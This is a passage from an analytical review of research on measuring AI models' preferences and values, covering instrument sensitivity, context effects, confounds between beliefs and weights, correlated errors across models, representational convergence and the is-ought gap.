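Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied the method of asking. The 15 outcomes all concern how models are treated, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations, and being free to leave a distressing conversation. Hung tested eight models, two of which share starting weights, on each outcome using five methods, with five repetitions.

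One instrument used the forced-choice question from *Utility Engineering* word for word. Two others offered the model points for choosing an option with a drawback, and made the drawback worse until the model gave up the points. One described the drawback in numbers and the other in words. In the fourth, the model had to state an exchange rate between outcomes directly, and in the fifth it had to predict its own next choice.

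Hung analysed the results with generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Only 12.4 per cent of the variation between models' rankings of the outcomes stayed the same across instruments, while 87.6 per cent depended on the particular combination of model, instrument and outcome. In simulated data with no instrument effect, this second share was below 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when any one model or instrument was dropped.

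The generalisability coefficient expresses how well the average over several instruments would predict the result from another set of instruments. Averaging over five divides the unstable part by five, so the coefficient can be at most

12.4 / (12.4 + 87.6/5) = 0.41

Variation between repetitions lowers it to the 0.348 that Hung reports. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. With a single instrument, as in most studies, the same formula gives only about 0.10.

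This is a serious problem for claims that one model values something more than another does. It bears less directly on whether models have similar values, because the calculation leaves out any ranking that all the models share. If the models had identical values, there would be no stable differences to measure, and nearly all the variation between models would come from the instruments and chance. Hung found no variance separating the models on 4 of the 15 outcomes. The 87.6 per cent is therefore compatible with very similar values.

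It does, however, weaken any similarity score that depends on one instrument. A particular wording may push all models towards the same answers, so that they agree for reasons that have little to do with their values. Hung's headline ratio doesn't measure this effect.

The study is also narrow. Its main analysis excludes three of the eight models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers. Developers may train their models specifically on how to discuss shutdown or memory, which could make preferences about these outcomes unusually sensitive to wording. We can't assume that preferences about poverty or asteroids are equally unstable.

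### The same choice in different tasks

People mostly use models for tasks, such as drafting an article, rather than asking them bare questions about the state of the world. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the preferences. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 and two Llamas, the same choices in five contexts. One context was the bare question. In the other four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and could reason briefly within the task before choosing.

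For 50 outcomes of the kind used in *Utility Engineering*, models continued to rank whole categories of outcome in much the same way, but rankings within a category varied considerably. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

The mathematics of exchange rates helps to explain how they can move so much while the broad order holds. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N units of a good with a curve of the form a ln N + b. If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of the first equal N₂ units of the second when

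N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

A change in utility thus multiplies the exchange rate. When a is 0.3, changing the utility gap between the two goods by 0.27 multiplies the rate by about 2.5. This also makes the most quoted result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, much more fragile than the ranking behind it.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, they compared the country rankings from every pair of contexts, and found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. Context had much more effect than paraphrasing or the randomness setting. Rankings changed least often in the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60 comparisons), and most often in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60). More capable models are therefore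 not necessarily more consistent in every respect, although noisy answers also make shifts harder to detect.

Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when it answered the bare question and poorer countries more when it wrote the video script. Models can therefore be alike in how their preferences change with the task, as well as in the preferences themselves. This may be because the models learned the attitudes of the same websites, or because people express different attitudes in different kinds of writing, a pattern that any large sample of text would contain.

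Models can have similar preferences even if those preferences depend on context. If a change in context shifts every model's answers the same way, the models will agree in each context even though none has a fixed set of values. But *Utility Engineering* measured agreement mainly by asking questions without any surrounding context, so its similarity scores may not hold for models carrying out tasks.

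### Newer models

The most capable model in the original comparison was GPT-4o, from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) extends the exchange-rate method to how newer models value people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon. The Center for AI Safety publishes the country data for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek.

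These four models come from four different developers, so they are a more varied group than the high-scoring models of 2025. Comparing them could show how much capable models agree, but not whether agreement rises with capability, because all four are capable. Their rankings of countries would also be a safer basis for comparison than the exchange rates, which change easily with context.

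## Agreement about facts and agreement about values

Two models may both want a government to adopt a policy because they care about the same things. They may also care about different things and believe that the policy will bring both. Their utilities look the same in either case, because a preference depends on what the model believes an outcome will bring and how much the model cares about those effects. Two models' values can therefore appear very similar because the models share beliefs, as well as because they care about the same things.

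### Beliefs and weights

If the consequences of an outcome simply add up, a model's utility for outcome o is

u(o) = w₁b₁(o) + w₂b₂(o) + …

where b₁(o) is how much of one consequence the model expects from o, w₁ is the weight it puts on a unit of that consequence, and so on for the others. Real preferences may be more complicated, but the sum is enough to show the difficulty.

Suppose two models both expect a policy to raise wages by 2 per cent and employment by 2 per cent. The first gives wages a weight of 0.8 and employment 0.2, and the second does the reverse. Both assign the policy a utility of 2, so they agree. Now suppose they are told in the prompt that the policy raises wages by 2 per cent but lowers employment by 2 per cent. The first model assigns it a utility of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the second assigns it 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2. If having no policy is worth zero, the first now supports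 the policy and the second opposes it, which shows that they had agreed only because they shared a belief about economics.

Two models with the same values can also disagree about a policy because they expect it to have different effects. Suppose both weight wages and employment at 0.5. The first expects the policy to raise both by 2 per cent, while the second expects it to raise wages by 2 per cent but cut employment by 4 per cent. The policy then has a utility of 2 for the first model and −1 for the second.

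More capable models know more, so their beliefs about what each outcome would lead to should be more accurate and therefore more alike. This alone could explain some of the increase in similarity as test scores rise, even if how much the models value each consequence never changed.

With the method behind that finding, a model's answers can depend heavily on its factual beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues described the options to each model as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. One option is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2 per cent to combat inflation. To judge it, a model has to infer how bad inflation is and whether the increase will work.

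They also found direct signs that the utilities reflect causal beliefs. They wrote 20 small scenarios, such as one in which Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. In larger models, the utility of working hard was closer to the average of the two endings' utilities, weighted by realistic odds of each. The match disappeared when they used unrealistic odds. So part of what looks like valuing hard work is a belief about what hard work leads to.

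### How easy items hide disagreement

Even with the facts fixed, a high correlation can hide a disagreement about values. For example, suppose six outcomes differ in how many lives are saved or lost and in whether AI systems gain or lose autonomy. Models A and B both give lives a weight of 1, but A gives AI autonomy a weight of 0.2 and B gives it −0.2.

| Lives | AI autonomy | Utility for A | Utility for B |
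|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −5 | −1 | −5.2 | −4.8 |
| −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Both columns average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

249.84 / √(254.16 × 246.16) ≈ 0.999

Yet the models give opposite rankings to the two outcomes that differ only in autonomy. This barely lowers the correlation, because lives account for nearly all the variation in the list. Even if the autonomy weights were 1 and −1, so that each model weighted a unit of autonomy as heavily as a life, the correlation would still be 0.97.

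The 500-outcome set has a similar mix of items. Almost anyone would rank a fall in global poverty above a devastating asteroid impact, and that ranking reveals little about how a model would rank AIs becoming citizens of Japan. A similarity score for the whole set depends most on the outcomes with the most extreme utilities, which are probably the ones people dispute least.

### Four ways to separate them

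Researchers can stipulate the facts in the prompt, as in the wages example. Mazeika and colleagues stipulated probabilities by offering models explicit lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They contrast these with implicit lotteries, where the model has to estimate the odds itself. One example is a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028, because the value of that outcome depends on which Democrat is likely to win. If two models agree about an explicit lottery, shared guesses about its odds can't be the reason.

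However, a stipulation covers only the facts it mentions. A model told that a policy lowers employment may still assume that the unemployed receive generous benefits. It may also ignore a stipulation that contradicts what it learned in training. Asking the model afterwards what the policy did would show whether it registered the stipulated facts, but not whether it used them to choose.

Another approach keeps the original question and measures beliefs separately. The researcher asks each model how much every policy would change wages, employment and anything else that seems relevant, then estimates the weights that best connect those answers to its utilities. This keeps the choices realistic, but it works only if the consequences vary independently. If a model expects every policy to change wages and employment by the same amount b, its utility is (w₁ + w₂)b, and adding more policies won't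 separate the two weights. The method also counts any belief the researcher omitted or measured badly as part of the model's values. And a model might adjust its stated beliefs to suit the option it favours, as people sometimes do.

Matched pairs avoid much of this by holding the expected consequences constant and varying only what is valued, as with the two middle outcomes in the table. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a related design to test what models infer about a user. In the examples, an invented user always chose an option that combined one value with one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over one that combined justice with informal language. The test then swapped the superficial features and asked the model which option the user would choose. Nine models followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, compared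 with 50 per cent for guessing.

The benchmark measures a model's predictions about someone else, not the model's own values. But the same swap could show which of two linked attributes drives a model's own choices. Matched pairs reveal the direction of a preference more easily than its strength. For example, Models A and B clearly differ on autonomy when nothing else is at stake, yet they would make the same choice whenever a life depended on it.

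The simplest precaution is to report contested items separately from easy ones. The contested items have to be chosen without using the models' answers, for example by surveying people, because selecting items on which the models differ would guarantee a low score. Measurement noise also lowers the correlation more when the true utilities of the items vary less. Suppose two models have identical true utilities and each measurement adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The correlation is 9/10, or 0.9, over a full set where the true utilities have a variance of 9, but 0.5 over a contested subset where their variance is 1. Comparing the two scores therefore requires correcting for reliability.

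### Applying them to published outcomes

These methods are most useful for policy proposals. The case for a carbon tax, or for most of the 150 American proposals in *Utility Engineering*, depends on disputed predictions, and people who disagree about such proposals often disagree about both their effects and their goals. If models cluster politically on these proposals, they may share values or only predictions about what the policies would do. Telling the models which effects to assume would help distinguish these two explanations.

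The exchange-rate questions are closer to matched pairs, because they vary the number of lives and the country but little else. A model's answers can still depend on other beliefs, such as how many more years a person saved in each country would live. For named individuals, Mazeika and colleagues measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one. This fixes the size of the benefit to the person, but the answers can still depend on predictions about that person's actions, such as what Vladimir Putin would do with an extra year.

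Preferences about personal gains are hard to interpret for different reasons. A model's preference for $500,000 over $10 is too obvious to tell us much. Choosing between a kayak and a horse involves little factual dispute, but a language model can use neither, so it has to imagine what receiving one would mean. If two models agree, they may be imagining the same kind of recipient. Some comparisons between countries are questions of fact rather than value. When Trhlik and colleagues asked models which country had the higher life expectancy, models that agreed could simply have been right.

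### When models are wrong together

Different models may give the same correct answer simply because it is true, so the mistakes they share are better evidence of a common source, as they are with pupils suspected of copying.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its probability of "yes" minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Some models might have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, going from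 0.77 to 0.78.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both errors contain the same o. Imagine two forecasters who ignore the questions and independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. Each set of probabilities has a variance of 1/12. If half the events happen, o has a variance of 1/4, and the errors correlate at

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters with nothing in common would thus show the same error correlation as the models. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier work, but the contrast holds only if that work measured errors in the same way. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative, because the outcome o is constant within each group.

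In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. They measured errors in powers of ten. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, much as people do, with the crossover near two million. Leaning towards the middle is a sensible response to uncertainty, so models could share this error without a common source. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the trend, a correction the previous study lacks, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They note that similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain this. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers as possibly wrong, too few to account for most of the shared error.

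Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

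Random picking is a low standard, though, because people who write tests try to include a tempting wrong answer. If 75 per cent of mistaken models choose the most tempting option and the others attract 15 and 10 per cent, two models choosing independently will agree with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.60

This is the figure Kim and colleagues observed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for models favouring certain answer positions. On 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 still shared wrong answers with two of three Claude models more often than the baseline predicts. However, the baseline doesn't account for some options being more tempting than others.

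Yes-or-no questions have the opposite weakness, since models that get one wrong must all give the same answer. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four developers 3,000 such questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If their errors were independent and the questions equally hard, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many. Fukui attributes this to their shared training data. However, many of the errors were claims that a script was used for religion when it wasn't, according to Fukui's database, and a model that knew little about a script might guess that it was because so many scripts were.

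### Common ancestry and capability

Models from different families also make many of the same errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Part of each correlation reflects the difficulty of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra similarity within families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba, rather than two Qwen models of different sizes. The company that made a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model adds independent evidence.

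Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Convergence on the same tempting options could hardly produce so close a match, so an undisclosed common source seems likely.

More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

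κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they were right independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.28. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

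Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, κ rose with accuracy. This comparison was meant to rule out distillation, but it can't fully do so because developers can train on a competitor's outputs. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 per cent of questions and capable models give the true answer to all of them. These questions make up 40 per cent of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90 per cent, but at most 10 per cent of those of a model that scores 60 per cent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six of 198 science questions on which four models from different families all gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In two, the answer was right and only its format differed from the key. In another,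 the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

Some developers' newer models make forecasts that differ from the others'. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave several models the same background research on 113 events and compared their predicted probabilities directly, which avoids the problem with o. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made closely similar predictions, while Grok 4 differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination of forecasts worsened its score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. They suggest that Grok's pretraining may have been distinctive, though they didn't test this. Their comparison covers predictions rather than errors, so the other three may agree partly because they read the same evidence correctly.

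Even real shared errors do not establish that training corpora overlap, because models trained on entirely separate samples of human writing would each learn a misconception that runs through all of it. Spiro compared how much the models and Metaculus forecasters overestimated events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT appeared, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which suggests that the models had learned common human biases, though with only five areas the result falls just short of statistical significance. Shared errors do show that models are not independent guides to the truth.

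### No answer key for values

Researchers can test models for shared errors only if they know which answers are wrong. When eight models agree that Heinz should steal the drug, there is no agreed answer key to check the verdict against, and whether one could exist is a philosophical question. Without a key, researchers can't identify agreement on wrong answers, which the truth can't explain. Goel and colleagues' measure can't be used either, because it calculates chance agreement from each model's accuracy.

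When human opinion stands in for known correct answers, the comparison shows whether models differ from people in similar ways, which may not mean that they share errors. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and treated human ratings as the truth while acknowledging that such judgments are subjective. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Because both models in a pair are compared with the same human ratings, any peculiarity of the raters looks like an error that the models share. This problem would be worse for moral questions, since a different group of raters might count the same answers as correct.

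A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent whatever the right values are. If two models had the same unusual cycles, one could suspect a common source without judging their values. But Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models, which leaves little to compare in the models whose similarity most needs explaining.

The test for shared errors applies to the factual beliefs behind a preference. If two models favour a policy because both wrongly expect it to raise employment, employment figures can reveal that mistake, but not whether the models gave employment the right weight.

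## Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

Models from different developers share many factual beliefs, including wrong ones, and may also organise what they know in similar ways internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a good enough learner would recover the objects behind them.

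If the hypothesis is right, separate learners can find the same structure without copying one another, which gives defenders of convergent value formation a precedent. Research from 2026 has narrowed the hypothesis considerably.

### Measuring what models treat as alike

A neural network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. We can compare two networks' representations by looking at which inputs each network places close together. We can't compare the vectors number by number, because they may differ in length and the same position may stand for different things in each network.

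To compare a language model with an image model, researchers use pictures with captions. The image model receives the picture and the language model receives the caption. Suppose we have five such pairs and find the nearest neighbour of each item in both models:

| Item | Nearest in the language model | Nearest in the image model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Orange | Tennis ball | No |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
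| Tennis ball | Tennis racket | Lemon | No |
| Tennis racket | Tennis ball | Guitar | No |
| Guitar | Tennis racket | Tennis racket | Yes |

The models agree on two of the five items, so their alignment is 0.4. More generally, let N₁(i) be the set of the k items nearest to item i in the first model, and N₂(i) the same set in the second. The score for item i is

|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

which is the share of neighbours that the models have in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average with n items. That is 0.25 here, so 0.4 is not much better than chance.

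Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models that differed in design, training objective and dataset. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than models that did badly. They then compared language models with image models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the image models. But the alignment score, which measures the share of nearest neighbours two models have in common, reached only 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours compared for each item. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

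### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because they have to perform many tasks. Many internal arrangements would let a network tell cats from dogs, but fewer would also let it judge distances and read road signs. Predicting text involves many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or someone's mood.

Capacity may matter too. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead, while large networks can all reach it. Networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows stronger with size. That would keep a large network from using its spare capacity to learn a complicated representation that other networks don't share.

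These pressures could make models alike without making them accurate, and they apply only to models with broad tasks. Huh and colleagues concede that a system that predicts protein structures might share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. They add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the representations are converging to.

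### The argument from co-occurrence

To argue that models converge on reality itself, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. With enough data, it learns vectors whose inner product, a measure of how similar two vectors are, equals the pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

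PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

Here P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b together, and P(a) P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If rain and umbrellas each appear 1 per cent of the time and appear together 0.5 per cent of the time, their PMI is log(0.005 / 0.0001), or about 3.9.

Each picture corresponds to one sentence, so pictures of rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as the sentences about them. A learner trained only on pictures will therefore learn the same similarities as one trained only on sentences, and these are the similarities between the events themselves.

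The proof depends on the one-to-one match, which real data lacks. Huh and colleagues point out that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture, and that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. They expect the information that two sources share to limit how closely models can align, and found that more detailed captions raised the scores. The assumption of a one-to-one match looks especially weak for moral subjects. A photograph of one man handing money to another doesn't show whether he is repaying a debt or paying a bribe.

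Evidence from colour supports the argument better. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in small photographs, and compared this with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched human colour perception.

### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. First, larger models have longer vectors, and some measures give unrelated models higher scores as their vectors get longer. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once. Second, larger models have more layers, each with its own representation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only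 the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons. Two models with 10 layers each produce 100 scores, and two with 30 layers each produce 900.

Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random one, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. From many shuffles they obtained a threshold τ that a chance score exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated version of a score s is

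(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that the overall layout converges.

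Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may itself remove a real trend. When researchers report only the best match between layers, the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score. For CKA, this chance score can grow faster with model size than the observed score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model appears less aligned after calibration.

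Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. The calibrated correlation kept its sign in all four families when they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had.

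This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. How the vectors are prepared also matters a great deal, and can change even the result that survived calibration. With a different method, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score.

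### Broad categories and fine detail

The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which items are in the set. In the five-item example, the guitar is nearest to the tennis racket in both models, partly because the set contains nothing else musical. If we added a drum kit, the guitar would probably be nearest to that in the language model but might still be nearest to the racket in the image model, so the two would no longer match.

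Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by looking for the neighbours of 1,024 captioned pictures, first among the same 1,024 and then among as many as 15 million. With ten neighbours, the score between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

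When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the score between language and image models remained stable. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but not on which items within a category are most alike. Given a picture of a car, for example, the image model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

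Shi and colleagues object that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. But this is compatible with agreement being only coarse. In their test, the median score for language and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, while the score for Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point hardly changed.

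Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. When they measured capability with tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, alignment with image models levelled off among models stronger than those in the 2024 study. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or a test of common sense.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. For each model, the researchers connected all the items by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. This suggests that models agree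 on which things are related across the whole collection, but not on how closely. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so the tree adds little to the simpler measure.

### Untrained models

If models became similar by learning about the world, untrained models should have little in common. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then compared untrained versions with random weights. The untrained models were more similar, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. The nearest-neighbour score, which is less sensitive to the length of the vectors, also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435.

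Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from the problems themselves and the networks' shared design. A high raw score is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same things about reality. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, but trained models may still have learned something in common. Untrained networks might group problems by length or wording and trained ones by meaning, so a lower score could still reflect more shared knowledge. The trained models' score was also 0.830 on problems that most models solved and 0.897 on those that most failed, so the comparison with 0.864 depends on which problems the average includes.

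### One distribution of text

A simpler explanation for the similarity of language models is that they learn to predict the same text, whatever its relation to reality. Models that fitted the same distribution of text perfectly would all assign the same probabilities to the next token, whether the text was true, false or prejudiced. Models should therefore become more alike as they improve.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how far this happens in practice. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five training runs of each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers compared the runs' predictions for 4,662 tokens of text by the Kullback–Leibler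 divergence

D = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. D is 0 when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37.

The models' similarity changed in four phases during training. For about the first 16 steps, all of them treated every token as almost equally likely. From then until about step 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. Once they began to use context, they diverged sharply until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started.

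The models kept getting better at predicting text throughout this time. They could diverge while improving because each approached the same target differently, just as two people walking to a town by different roads can move apart while both get closer to it.

Runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare words ended further apart than they were at the start of training. Training on the same corpus therefore doesn't guarantee the same predictions, at least in models this small. Much of what a text conveys about values depends on the kinds of words on which the runs agreed least. Still, the larger models slowly returned to agreement, as the simpler explanation predicts, and today's models are far larger than any in the study.

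This explanation doesn't cover the alignment between language and image models, which don't share a text distribution. But that alignment is coarse, and Koepke and colleagues would expect broad categories to match anyway because the models' internet data overlaps.

### What an argument about values can use

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that capable models agree on which things are alike. Language and image models agree on broad categories, but language models agree with one another in far more detail. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of photographs from the same category, such as one kind of animal. The models' rankings of which captions were most similar correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families.

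An argument about values could therefore start from the premise that separately trained language models organise human concepts in similar ways. They might all place bribery close to fraud, for example. Even this premise goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiments used pictures, captions and reasoning problems rather than moral concepts. And if the premise is true, models that group actions alike might still not prefer the same ones.

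Usama and Chang give a reason for caution about that last step. They divided each model's layers at the point where the representation first indicated whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models may therefore represent a question in much the same way but process it differently to reach an answer.

All these learners also got their data from people, who wrote the text and mostly chose what to photograph. Their agreement, like their shared errors, could therefore come from the way people usually describe the world. Huh and colleagues expect that larger models will reproduce the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them.

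## From shared concepts of value to shared values: the is-ought gap

If separately trained models organise human concepts in similar ways, it is tempting to conclude that they will also have similar values. The argument has three steps:

1. Capable models converge on how the world is.
2. Human values are part of the world.
3. So capable models converge on human values.

The conclusion could mean that capable models form similar and accurate ideas of what people value, which the premises support, or that the models come to favour those things themselves, which the premises give no reason to expect. A con artist, for example, needs to know what his victims value in order to deceive them, but he does not care about it himself.

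The main weakness of the argument is the step from capturing human values to having them. The evidence that models converge on one picture of the world is also limited. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share a structure, but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure might reflect only the biology, surroundings and culture of the people who produced the data. An argument about human values could still hold if so, since human culture is what the models would have to capture.

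### The same knowledge with different weights

If a model's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the outcome's expected effects, those effects can include other people's approval. Suppose an employee discovers that her brother has stolen from their firm. Two models predict equally well how people who prize honesty and people who prize loyalty would judge her options. Model A gives a weight of 0.9 to approval from those who prize honesty and 0.1 to approval from those who prize loyalty, while Model B does the reverse.

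| Option | Approval from people who prize honesty | Approval from people who prize loyalty | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Stay silent | −1 | 2 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

Model A prefers reporting him and Model B prefers silence, although they agree on every fact about human values in the table. Teaching them more about either outlook would correct the approval figures but would not change how much weight each model gives to each outlook. A model with negative weights would choose whatever people hated most, and it would need the same knowledge to identify that option.

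A pretraining corpus contains sermons, war memoirs and business advice, and knowing the outlook behind each text helps a model predict how it continues. A model that predicts them all has learned many value systems and can write, or act, in line with any of them.

### Hume on knowing and willing

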